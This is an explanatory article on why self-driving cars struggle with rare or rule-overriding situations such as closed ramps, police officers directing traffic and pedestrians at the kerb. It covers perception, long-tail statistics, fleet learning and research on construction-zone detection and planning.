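# Hard driving situations for self-driving cars: construction zones, police directions and pedestrians

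## How a self-driving car drives, and what the long tail is

A self-driving car does all of its own driving, without relying on a person to take over. Engineers call the hardware and software that drive the car an automated driving system. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

Many ordinary cars can steer themselves along a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible. This kind of driver assistance is Level 2 on the scale the industry takes from the engineering society SAE, and a robotaxi is Level 4. A driver-assistance system can leave an unusual or confusing situation to the driver, whereas a robotaxi must deal with it, stop, or call on remote assistance (people elsewhere who answer queries from the car or suggest a path, without steering it directly).

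By October 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had around 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Huxiu's *Robotaxi，光会“开车”还不够* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) cites state data for September showing about 357,000 a week in California alone. China had more than 4,000 robotaxis, and Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities worldwide, including those where it only tests, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab was only starting out, with 319 registered in Texas.

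Self-driving cars can do well on ordinary roads. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) up to June 2026 than average human drivers would have had.

Each robotaxi drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather conditions, speeds and hours it was designed for. A company might exclude snow or motorways, for example. This works well for hazards the company can predict, since it can park its cars when the forecast is bad. It doesn't help much with road works that appear overnight, or with an officer who steps into a junction after a crash. A city taxi service also can't avoid pedestrians, because it has to drive where its customers are.

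### One left turn

A robotaxi is waiting to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so the car must give way to oncoming traffic. A van is coming the other way. A woman stands at the edge of the crossing on the street the car will turn into.

The car has to detect what is around it, forecast what those things will do and choose its own path. Engineers call these tasks perception, prediction and planning.

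Waymo's cars perceive the road with cameras, lidar and radar, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each supplies. Cameras pick up colour and text, so they can show that the light is green. Lidar measures distance with pulses of laser light, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points that software can use to work out the shape and position of the van. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view. Software then merges the three streams, which helps it catch mistakes it would miss with only one. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a stop sign in the camera image that lidar data shows to be a reflection in a shop window.

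The output is a list of objects. It might contain a van 60 metres from the middle of the junction, approaching at 15 metres a second, and a pedestrian standing still, facing the road. The list should also cover things that have gone out of sight. If a cyclist disappears behind a parked lorry, the software has to allow for the possibility that the cyclist might still be there.

Prediction then forecasts where everything on the list will be over the next several seconds, often with more than one possible future for each. The van will probably go straight on and reach the middle of the junction in four seconds. The woman is harder to predict because she may set off at once or wait to see what the car does.

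Planning compares the paths open to the car. Suppose the turn takes five seconds. Going now would put the car in front of the van, so the car waits. When the van has passed and the woman has crossed, the planner selects a smooth curve into the correct lane. The last piece of software, called control, converts the curve into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this sequence as the classical design. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the plan can change as soon as the woman moves.

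The car has much of the information it needs for this junction before it arrives. Robotaxi companies commonly store a detailed map of the streets they serve, called a high-definition or HD map. It can supply the position of the stop line, the lane from which a left turn is legal, the traffic light that controls that lane, and the route across the unmarked middle of the junction. The sensors must detect the colour of the light, all other road users, and anything that has changed since the map was last updated.

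Waymo calls its map a "prior", a term from statistics for a starting assumption that new evidence can overturn. Waymo says the map lets the onboard computer devote its processing to what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But the software has to detect when the map is wrong, or the car may follow a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

### Separate modules or one network

The left turn above followed the older, modular design, in which perception, prediction and planning are separate programs. Each passes its results to the next in a form engineers can read, such as boxes around objects and lines for their expected paths. If the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can find the program at fault and fix it without rebuilding the others.

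Problems arise where one module passes its output to the next. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with planning, and a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. For example, a perception module that reports a police officer directing traffic as a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead is correct by detection standards, but its output omits the officer's raised palm, so the planner has no information about the gesture.

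An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path. Training adjusts the whole network at once to produce good driving, so in principle anything in the image can affect the path, including raised palms. People also have to label fewer intermediate things by hand, as Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *WOD-E2E*.

The drawback is that nobody can easily explain why the network chose the path it did. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued against relying on one such network in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models hallucinate and a car in traffic can't just try again. Waymo has a stake in this argument, since a shortcut would help its newer rivals catch up. But the academic comparison *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026)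 also treats the lack of interpretability as a significant problem.

In practice, the two designs now overlap. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that the company trains end to end, with components that exchange learned strings of numbers instead of boxes and lines. The system also outputs explicit objects and a road layout, so a separate program can check each proposed path and block any that would break a traffic law or risk a collision. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that both companies now train end to end. Readers can therefore tell fairly little about a car's system from the term "end-to-end" alone.

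To help with strange scenes, Waymo's design includes a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The company finds such models too slow to control a car and weak at judging space, so a faster network does the driving and the VLM supplies hints. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it may be clear, so software that looks only for clear space would drive past. The VLM can add a signal to turn around or take another route.

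### What counts as the long tail

The long tail is the large set of driving situations that are each rare but together occur often enough to matter. The term describes the shape of a bar chart. If a year of driving were charted with one bar for each type of situation, and the most common on the left, a few bars would be much taller than the rest. These would be situations like following a lane, waiting at a red light and turning at an ordinary junction. The bars would then drop steeply and continue far to the right, low and nearly flat. This low stretch is the tail, and it includes situations such as a mattress in the road or a flooded underpass.

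There is no agreed point where the tail begins. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) started from a chart much like the one above. They ranked the contents of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, by frequency and drew the line where the most common types add up to 80% of the total. Driving straight on and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, so overtaking falls in the tail. Driving at night does too, because about 88% of the scenes were recorded in daytime, even though night driving is routine for a taxi service. A tail measured on a dataset therefore depends partly on when and where the recordings were made.

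Xu and colleagues, who work at Waymo, were far stricter. They ran an automatic filter over logs covering 6,391,012 miles to find eleven kinds of difficult scenes, including construction zones and encounters with pedestrians. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then removed about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the original distance. If the same share held across Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, its cars would have driven about 80,000 such miles. This estimate is rough because it depends on what the filter looked for, but at that rate a large fleet encounters long-tail situations every day.

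In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng complain that people use the phrase "long tail" without formally defining it, and argue that what matters is how rare the dangerous events are, whatever the shape of the curve. Their complaint is fair, but the loose meaning is good enough for most purposes, provided nobody compares percentages from different groups.

An edge case is narrower. It is a single unusual situation that a system's makers did not build or train it to handle. Regulators and companies dispute which situations count as edge cases. The dispute matters because calling a failure an edge case suggests that nobody could reasonably have prepared for it, which is plausible for a donkey in the road but much less so for a lane closure.

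The donkey is a real example. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) gathered 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets, and annotators spent eight months checking every image for 90 kinds of rare object or scene. Each of the 30 rarest kinds appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with public labels. In *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from a company that sells software for searching such data, Mostipak counted donkeys in nine of them.

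Mostipak separates rare objects like the donkey from rare arrangements of common ones, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder. Perception software has been trained on many cyclists, so it may well detect this one and label it correctly. The planner may then leave the usual gap for a cyclist, which is too small for a ladder, even though nothing on the list of objects looks wrong. The label also makes such scenes hard for engineers to find in their recordings, because a search for "cyclist" returns every cyclist.

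The distinction matters for construction zones. Traffic cones are among the 90 "rare" classes in SearchAD, but Mostipak counts roughly 125,000 labelled cones there, compared with 32 firefighters. Software therefore has plenty of cones to learn from, but how the crew sets them out, and what a driver should conclude from the layout, varies from site to site. Wagner and colleagues go further, arguing that decisions in rare situations, rather than perception, have long been the bottleneck for the whole field.

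### A ramp, an officer and a kerb

A robotaxi on a motorway is heading for its usual exit. Its stored map shows the ramp as open, but a crew is resurfacing it and has put a slanting row of cones across the entrance and a "ramp closed" sign on the verge. Near the middle of the row, the crew has left a gap for its own lorries, which a car could easily fit through. A human driver understands that the cones close the whole entrance. The robotaxi has to infer this from separate orange objects, follow the closure instead of the map and the painted lane, and find another way to the passenger's address. The ramp is a construction zone, a stretch of road where road works have changed the layout or rules. The cones and the sign are temporary traffic control devices, the general term for the cones, barrels, barriers, signs and arrow boards that override the permanent markings.

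The car is back at its junction with a green light. Two cars have collided on the far side, and a police officer is standing in the middle of the road, holding one palm towards the robotaxi and waving the cross traffic through with the other hand. The cameras identify the light's colour correctly, but the officer's directions override the signal. The car must pick out the officer from the bystanders, work out that the palm is meant for its own lane, and stay where it is despite the green light. A pedestrian hailing a cab may hold up an arm in much the same way, but that gesture should not stop traffic.

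In the last scene, a man stands at the kerb beside a crossing with no traffic lights, looking at his phone. He may be about to cross, or he may be waiting for a friend. The map is correct, every object is common, and the usual traffic rules apply, but the car can't detect what the man intends to do. He may not have decided yet, and his decision may depend on whether the car slows down. If the car stops for everyone who stands near a kerb, it will hardly get down a busy street, but if it always drives on as though they will stay there, someone will eventually step out.

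## Why the remaining situations are argued to be harder

Researchers and companies give three main explanations for why self-driving cars still struggle with scenes like the closed ramp, the police officer and the man at the kerb. The first is that such scenes are too rare to learn from. The second is that somebody has overridden the usual rules, so the car has to work out what to obey. The third is that people respond to the car, so its behaviour changes what it has to predict them doing. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

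### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng use "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so infrequent that nearly all driving data contain almost no information about them. They therefore think the problem does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If there were only one kind of dangerous event, and it happened once every million miles, the distribution would have no long tail, but a car would still have to learn about the event from a tiny fraction of its driving.

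Liu and Feng's mathematical argument is about training, in which a neural network learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers. At each step, software calculates which adjustment would improve the network's output on a batch of examples. This direction of improvement, called the gradient, is only an estimate, since another batch would give a slightly different result. Liu and Feng prove that if one example in a million bears on safety, a gradient estimated from all the examples has at least a million times the variance of one estimated from only the safety-critical examples. The proof assumes that routine driving adds nothing to the gradient on average, and that individual gradients are about as large in routine scenes as in dangerous ones. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly for the problem to appear.

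Developers could train the network only on dangerous examples, but they would first have to find them. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng explain that these examples must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network learns what works as well as what fails. Existing methods for lopsided data can handle up to about a thousand common examples for every rare one, but Liu and Feng say the ratio in driving is often more than a million to one. Dangerous examples also become harder to collect as the car improves, because a car that halves its rate of near misses has to drive twice as far to record the next hundred.

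Rarity also makes progress hard to measure. Suppose an event has probability *p* of happening in any given mile, and a fleet drives *n* miles. The fleet should meet about *pn* events, but the count will typically be off by about √(*pn*) due to chance. As a share of the count, that error is 1/√(*pn*), so reducing it to 10% requires *pn* = 100, or *n* = 100/*p* miles. For an event that happens once per million miles, that is 100 million miles. Being 95% sure of landing within 10% would take nearly four times as many. At 4 million miles a week, 100 million miles takes about six months. Engineers will probably have changed the software by then, so the measured rate will partly reflect older versions.

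Most miles driven in random testing provide little information about rare failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, the cars don't collide even if the one in front brakes hard. Collisions happen only near the edge of safe operation, which random testing rarely reaches.

### One fault or a thousand

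When a team fixes faults as they turn up, each fix helps less if the danger is spread across many different faults. Suppose two cars each make a dangerous mistake once per million miles. In the first car, a single fault causes all the mistakes, so one successful fix removes the danger. The second car has a thousand separate faults that each show up once per billion miles, so fixing one lowers the rate of dangerous mistakes by only 0.1%.

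Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument with larger numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe "surprise" every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once per 100 million miles, the testers will meet each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each appearing once per 100 billion miles, the testers will meet only about 1% of them. Fixing that 1% reduces the rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

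If nobody fixes anything until the end, the testers will record about a thousand surprises whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000. They can tell the two cases apart by how often problems repeat, because the same ones keep coming back if there are 100 kinds, while almost every incident is new if there are 100,000.

Koopman's numbers illustrate what would happen if the tail were heavy, meaning that a huge number of very rare events together made up much of the risk, but they don't show that it is heavy. He put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the real world, and in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) he said only that a heavy tail *could* defeat a simple process of driving, failing and fixing. He has since become more pessimistic, writing in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the industry will probably not solve the problem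 through training in the foreseeable future.

The best reason to expect a heavy tail is that ordinary features combine in many ways. Seventeen yes-or-no features, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether a lorry blocks the view, give 131,072 combinations, more than Koopman's 100,000. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a web forum post, argues that such rare problems differ in kind, so patching one won't fix the others.

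But counting combinations overstates the difficulty, because most of them need no special treatment. A car that brakes for pedestrians in the rain will usually also brake for them in the rain outside a shop. However, nobody knows in advance which combinations matter. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow, a common color for raincoats and high-visibility vests, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

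### Why learning may slow down in the tail

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology to carmakers, argues that learning from rare scenes is harder still. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) starts from the fact that common scenes often have several right answers. A driver behind a slow lorry could safely overtake or keep following, but a recording shows only what one driver did. Two nearly identical recordings can therefore push the network's internal numbers in opposite directions. These pushes average out to zero but leave some random drift, just as someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right rarely ends up where they started.

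After *T* training steps, the drift has grown in proportion to the square root of *T*. A rare scene with probability *p* has appeared about *pT* times by then, pushing the network in a consistent direction each time. The network learns the scene reliably only when the combined push outweighs the drift, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/*p*². A scene that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many training steps to learn, although the fleet needs only ten times the miles to measure how often it occurs.

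In this model, the amount of training needed depends on how quickly scenes become rarer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a power law, in which the *r*-th most common scene has a frequency proportional to 1/*r* raised to some power. If the power is 2, halving the share of situations the network has not learned takes 16 times as much training. If the power is 1.25, which makes rare scenes a larger share of the total, it takes about 1,000 times as much.

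These figures come from a toy model and from a company with a commercial interest, as the essay ends by directing readers to Mobileye's own way around the problem. The model is a very small network, although the essay predicts that larger ones would do even worse. A more serious limitation is that the right answer for each rare example can be set at random, independently of the others, so learning one rare scene needn't help with the next. Real scenes have more in common, so a car that has learned to respect a row of cones has also learned something useful about a row of barrels.

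### What a large fleet can learn

The usual reply to the rarity argument is that a large enough fleet meets rare events often. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so its cars should meet a one-in-a-million-mile event about four times a week. The company equates 220 million miles with 250 human lifetimes of driving, or about 880,000 miles each, so an ordinary driver might meet such an event once in a lifetime and couldn't pass the lesson on to thousands of other cars.

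This is a good answer to the curse of rarity for any single kind of event. In 2022, Liu and Feng described a "dilemma zone" in which self-driving cars were not safe enough to deploy widely, but could not become safer without the data from wide deployment. Waymo has since resolved this dilemma, at least for ordinary driving.

The reply is weaker if the tail is heavy. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would meet a particular one-in-a-billion-mile fault about once every five years, and one of Koopman's 100-billion-mile surprises about once every 480 years. If there were 100,000 different surprises that rare, the fleet would meet about four a week, but hardly ever the same one twice. Extra driving is also an inefficient way to find them, because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on simulating construction zones from dashcam videos, notes, each additional hour of fleet driving yields mostly common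 scenes.

Waymo's recent record includes both recurring problems and highly unusual events. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* discusses a recall report listing 13 events involving freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May 2026, or very roughly one every 1.6 million miles across the whole fleet. Koopman's argument treats problems that recur this often as fixable. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a man who ran into a San Francisco street on 4 July, set down a firework in front of a stopped Waymo and lit it. The car drove over the firework as it exploded. Engineers could hardly be expected to have a recording of such an event.

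Waymo's spokesperson told The New York Times that the rate of edge cases is falling as the company expands. This is plausible because recalls have increased more slowly than the fleet. Waymo issued three recalls between December 2025 and mid-August 2026 and three in the previous 22 months, so recalls became about two and a half times as frequent, while the fleet had grown more than fivefold since early 2025. Recalls are a crude measure, though, since one can cover a single incident or thirteen.

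A fleet also learns only from the events that somebody notices. Koopman told The New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation", and so tends to be overconfident instead of asking for help. Even after engineers identify a problem, retraining may not fix it. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, because it is hard to tell which new examples would change it. He admits this is speculation, but if he is right, engineers cannot assume that a fault will disappear once the fleet has encountered it.

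Companies can at least make better use of the rare scenes they have already recorded. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compared ways of giving such scenes more weight when training a planner from recorded driving. Every method led to far fewer collisions than weighting all the recordings equally. Picking scenes where the model was uncertain, or where the human driver did something unusual, improved safety more than picking them by hand-written rules. This raises *p* in Mobileye's formula, but it can't help with scenes that are missing from the recordings.

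A hazard can remain hard to learn even when it is no longer rare in the training data. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a car in a simulator repeatedly met pedestrians who had been hidden from view. It kept failing even after extended training, but results improved when an expert guided its exploration. The learner was much simpler than a commercial system, so this is weak evidence about robotaxis.

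### Knowledge from outside driving

Vision-language models offer another way to handle rare situations. They learn from huge collections of text and images, most of them unrelated to driving, so they may have learned what a firework is, or what a police officer's raised palm means, even if no robotaxi has ever encountered one. If this knowledge transfers to driving, rare scenes no longer have to be learned one at a time, and Koopman's sum and Mobileye's toy model are both too pessimistic.

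Liu and Feng consider general models promising. They point out that people learn to drive with fewer than a hundred hours of training, so learning from limited experience must be possible. People already have many years of experience of the rest of the world when they start learning, and a general model might supply something similar. Liu and Feng also warn that these models hallucinate.

Waymo attempts this with hints from its vision-language model, and gives the example of a police officer using hand signals at a collision. It doesn't say how often the hints are right. Franklin Trujillo, a Waymo manager, told The New York Times that the company's software increasingly works in a new city without retraining, and that the goal is to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". Working in a new city is evidence that driving skills transfer, but most of the driving there is still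 ordinary. Transfer to scenes that are strange in every city is harder, and there is not yet convincing evidence that reasoning models can do it.

### When someone overrides the rules

Rarity doesn't explain much of why lane closures are hard for self-driving cars. Three years before the freeway recall, Waymo (2023) was already driving around active construction zones "day and night", and said it was preparing its cars for hand-held signs, cones of all colours and sizes, and road works with missing signs. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) told companies that emergency scenes are not edge cases. Matthew Raifman, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told The New York Times that some so-called edge cases are edge cases for self-driving cars, "but not necessarily edge cases for transportation".

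One could defend the rarity argument by saying that construction zones are common but each has a different layout. *Dash2Sim* lists temporary lane closures among its rare layouts and classes construction zones as unusual in several ways at once. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. That definition is useful for engineers, but it makes rarity a circular excuse, since the company decides what to put in the training data.

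These situations are arguably harder because they suspend the rules the car normally relies on. On an ordinary street, the map, lane markings, signs and lights nearly always agree. At a closed exit ramp, the map and lane markings indicate that the car should take the exit, but cones block it. Better detection won't resolve this conflict, because the car may have detected everything correctly and still have to decide which source to follow.

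Koopman gives the example of a stop sign. If the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to show "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set includes. They differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A high-visibility vest or nearby cones would be clues, but the construction zone might be round a corner. In a third case, the stop sign is a picture on a child's backpack and has no authority.

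A car also has to work out whom an instruction is for. Fraunhofer's *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do* describes a 50 mph sign between a motorway and its exit lane. Human drivers understand from the context that the limit applies only to the exit. A car that gets this wrong may brake sharply in fast traffic. A car must also work out whom an officer's raised palm is meant for, which is harder because the officer may turn and direct it at a different lane a second later.

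A self-driving car has to establish that an instruction is genuine, current and meant for its own lane. Cones may be left over from yesterday's work, and a man waving in the road may be a police officer or a helpful bystander. Only after settling such questions can the car use a ranking of instructions, such as police officers above temporary signs and temporary signs above traffic lights. Traffic law already supplies much of this ranking, and a computer could store it.

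The right action can also look like a violation. *Dash2Sim* refers to "'illegal'-but-correct" manoeuvres, such as crossing a solid line because a crew has moved the lane. These are difficult for software that checks each planned path against traffic law, as Waymo's does. The checker may block the correct path if it doesn't account for an officer waving the car through a red light, but if it accepts exceptions too easily, it no longer provides much protection.

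Stopping whenever the instructions conflict is cautious but not always safe. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain that a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can block an ambulance or a fire engine. At an emergency scene, that could do more harm than the minor collision the car was trying to avoid.

The most practical response is to give the car information about changes beforehand. Fraunhofer describes an approach in which fleet operators coordinate with local authorities on temporary road works and barriers and record them on the map. The map would then match the cones, leaving the car much less to work out. This should help with planned closures if crews report them and put the cones where they said they would, but it can't help with a collision that happened two minutes ago. Waymo's experience suggests that mapping has limits even for road works. According to Koopman's account of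 the recall report, the company's early measures in April included keeping cars out of mapped construction zones, and seven of the 13 events came after that.

### When people react to the car

The man at the kerb poses a problem even though no one has overridden any rules, because he and the car each respond partly to a guess about the other. He may step out if he thinks the car will stop, and the car may stop if its software predicts that he will step out. Liu and Feng give the similar example of two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road with vehicles parked along the side and spontaneously work out who should wait. In Liu and Feng's view, this is too much for a planner that follows a fixed set of rules.

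More recordings help less here than one might expect, because they don't show how people would have reacted if the car had driven differently. For example, if a woman waited at a crossing while a robotaxi drove past, the recording doesn't show what she would have done if the car had slowed down. Waymo found the same weakness in tests that simply replay recorded traffic, where everyone else moves exactly as before even if the car brakes or swerves.

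Engineers can instead use a simulation in which the other road users react. But simulated pedestrians are themselves forecasts of human behaviour, and they must be extremely accurate for the dangerous cases to be realistic. Liu and Feng give the example of a model whose probabilities are off by one in 10,000. That error would be trivial for most purposes, but it is a hundred times larger than the probability of a one-in-a-million event, so a simulation could badly misjudge how often people step out in front of the car. Forecasting errors also matter on the road. The car brakes unnecessarily if it wrongly expects someone to cross, and it may hit them if it wrongly expects them to wait.

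However, a car doesn't need to know what the man will do to avoid hitting him. It can slow down early enough to stop in time, whatever he does. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, which suggests that such caution, along with constant attention and quick reactions, prevents many of these crashes. That figure would be hard to explain if poor forecasting of people's behavior were as dangerous as this argument would require.

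Waiting for pedestrians to clear can cause long delays. After the 4 July fireworks in San Francisco, crowds filled the streets and Waymo's cars blocked junctions, trapping some drivers behind them for more than three hours. Waymo blamed a number of factors, and several cars had run out of battery, so pedestrians were only part of the cause. Still, waiting for a gap works poorly when 100,000 people are heading home.

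### Which explanation fits which scene

The closed ramp is hard mainly because the usual rules are overridden. Cones are among the most familiar objects in driving data, and only workers on foot and drivers changing lanes need to negotiate with the car. Rarity matters only because crews arrange cones in so many ways. A large fleet should help most in this scene, since its cars meet road works every day and the same mistakes recur. It is also the easiest of the three scenes to warn a car about in advance.

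A police officer directing traffic presents all three difficulties. The officer's directions override the light, and nobody can map them beforehand. Useful examples are probably scarcer than for road works, judging by SearchAD, which contains many cones but only a handful of firefighters. The officer is also watching the car, and may repeat a gesture, change it or walk over if the car doesn't respond. This is probably the hardest of the three scenes, and the one where general knowledge about uniforms and gestures can help most.

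Pedestrians at the kerb are difficult mainly because they react to the car. They are among the most common sights in city driving, so there are many recordings of people who stood there and did nothing. Dangerous moments, such as when someone steps out from behind a parked lorry, are much rarer. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on forecasting the movements of road users, reports that the accuracy of existing methods drops significantly in rare, safety-critical scenes. A forecasting model can therefore have an excellent average score based almost entirely on people who were never going to cross.

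## Reading construction zones

Road crews in the United States follow the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the Federal Highway Administration's national standard for signs, signals and road markings. The manual divides a construction zone into four parts. The advance warning area comes first and has only signs. In the transition area, a slanting row of cones or barrels, called a taper, moves traffic out of the closed lane. The activity area contains the crew and its machines, often with an empty stretch in front of them in case a driver fails to move over. In the termination area, traffic returns to its normal lanes.

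On a freeway, the manual recommends putting the first sign about a mile before the taper. Where the limit is 65 mph, the taper that closes a 12-foot lane should be at least 780 feet (about 240 metres) long, with cones no more than 65 feet (20 metres) apart. Alongside the work, the gap can double to 130 feet. A car could drive through gaps that size, but people stay out because they see the row of cones as a wall. A self-driving car has to detect the same barrier from a few small objects far apart.

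### Noticing the signs and cones

At 65 mph, a car takes about 55 seconds to cover the mile between the first sign and the taper. By then the signs are behind it, so the software has to remember them. Research systems often have no such memory. According to *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026), most look for construction objects one image at a time and don't distinguish between approaching a construction zone, driving through it and leaving it. Such a system might speed up at a break in the cones when the crew is just around the next bend.

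The software may also miss a sign behind a lorry, or obey one that the crew forgot to take down. Even when it reads a sign correctly, it still has to work out whether the sign applies to the car's route. "Ramp closed" matters only to a car that is about to take that ramp, and if two ramps are close together, the software has to determine which one is closed.

Cones are hard to detect from far enough away for a car to brake gently. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, a car needs about 210 metres to stop from 65 mph (its speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). At that distance, a cone 70 centimetres tall looks less than half the height of the full Moon. Crews therefore add arrow boards, large panels of flashing lamps. An arrow means drivers must change lanes, while lamps flashing at the four corners mean only "take care", with no lane closed. A single camera image may show the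 lamps while they are off, so the software needs a second or two of video to tell the patterns apart.

Cones are common in driving datasets, but recordings of whole construction zones were scarce until *ROADWork* (2024), by Anurag Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. The dataset has 4,375 videos from 18 US cities, with labels for devices and signs, written descriptions of scenes, and the human driver's path. *ROADWork* argues that no two construction zones are truly alike, and that recognising the objects in one is not enough to drive through it. Most of the research described below uses this dataset. Each video shows a single successful drive, so the dataset contains no mistakes and doesn't show whether another path would have been just as good.

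### Joining cones into a boundary

After detecting the cones, the software has to join them into a line to work out where the car may drive. The obvious method, joining each cone to its nearest neighbour, fails on a freeway. If there are cones on both sides of the open lane, the next cone in the same row may be 40 metres away, while one across the lane is less than 4 metres away. The software would then join cones across the lane and treat the only open lane as blocked. Limiting the joining distance doesn't solve this, because any limit long enough to connect a row would also allow connections across the lane.

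*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that grouped cones and drew an outline around each group, like a rubber band stretched around pegs. When a group included cones from both sides of the road, the outline covered the open lane and the car detected a blockage that wasn't there. The opposite error is to leave a gap in a row of cones that should be continuous, which creates a false entrance to the work area.

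Their own approach skips the joining step by using a neural network that directly outputs lane edges, construction-zone boundaries and possible driving paths, each as a smooth curve. They trained it on 149,478 simulated images and 5,178 real ones. They scored the results with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of predicted curves that are right with the share of true curves that the network found. A predicted curve counted as right only if it lay within half a metre of the true one on average.

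In the simulated towns used for training, the version of the network with a camera and lidar scored 0.97 for lane edges and 0.72 for construction-zone boundaries. In four simulated towns it had not seen, it scored 0.50 and 0.16. The boundaries are harder because they aren't painted on the road, and the drop in new towns suggests that the network had largely learned the specific places it trained in. Its boundary score rose to 0.55 on real images, but these covered only four scenarios, and the team fine-tuned the network on three of them and tested it on the fourth.

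### Deciding what is closed

Even when the software correctly identifies the boundary of a construction zone, it may still be unclear which lanes are open. Cones along the edge of a ramp may mean that workers are repairing the shoulder and traffic can pass, while cones slanting across the entrance close the ramp. The software has to combine the angle of the row with the signs and any arrow board, and some of these may be missing or out of view.

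Missing a lane closure is clearly a worse error than detecting one that isn't there, since the car may drive towards people at speed. But engineers can't program the car to treat every doubtful lane as closed, because it may then brake hard or stop on a freeway, where the drivers behind it have no reason to expect that.

Once the car has decided that the ramp is closed, it must override its stored map. A majority vote among the sources would give the wrong answer, because the map and the painted lines both show an open ramp and only the cones indicate a closure. The map and the paint amount to one piece of evidence, since the mapmaker recorded the lanes from the paint, and the cones are newer than both.

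In an earlier project, Sahu and colleagues built a system that switches between three modes: following the map, the painted lanes or the construction-zone boundary. Engineers can read the switching rules to see why the car acted as it did. But Sahu and colleagues now consider the rules a weakness, because the car has to identify the right mode first and the rules may not cover an unusual layout. A lane with cones on the left and ordinary paint on the right arguably needs two modes at once.

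### Choosing a path and a speed

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models usually detect the cones in a construction zone but then plan as if the cones weren't there, basing their reasoning on familiar things like traffic lights and pedestrians. They do this even though they have been trained on many pictures of road works.

In *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often the resulting path is wrong. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and three models built for driving, on scenes from *ROADWork* and compared each proposed path with the one the human driver took. A path failed if it was more than 50 pixels off on average and its end point was more than 100 pixels off. A scene counted as a failure if more than half of its paths failed. The models failed in 70% to 82% of scenes.

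The team measured errors in pixels because the videos lack accurate depth information. The scores are hard to interpret because a pixel near the bottom of the image may cover a centimetre of road, while one near the horizon may cover many metres. An error of 50 pixels could therefore be trivial or put the car in the wrong lane.

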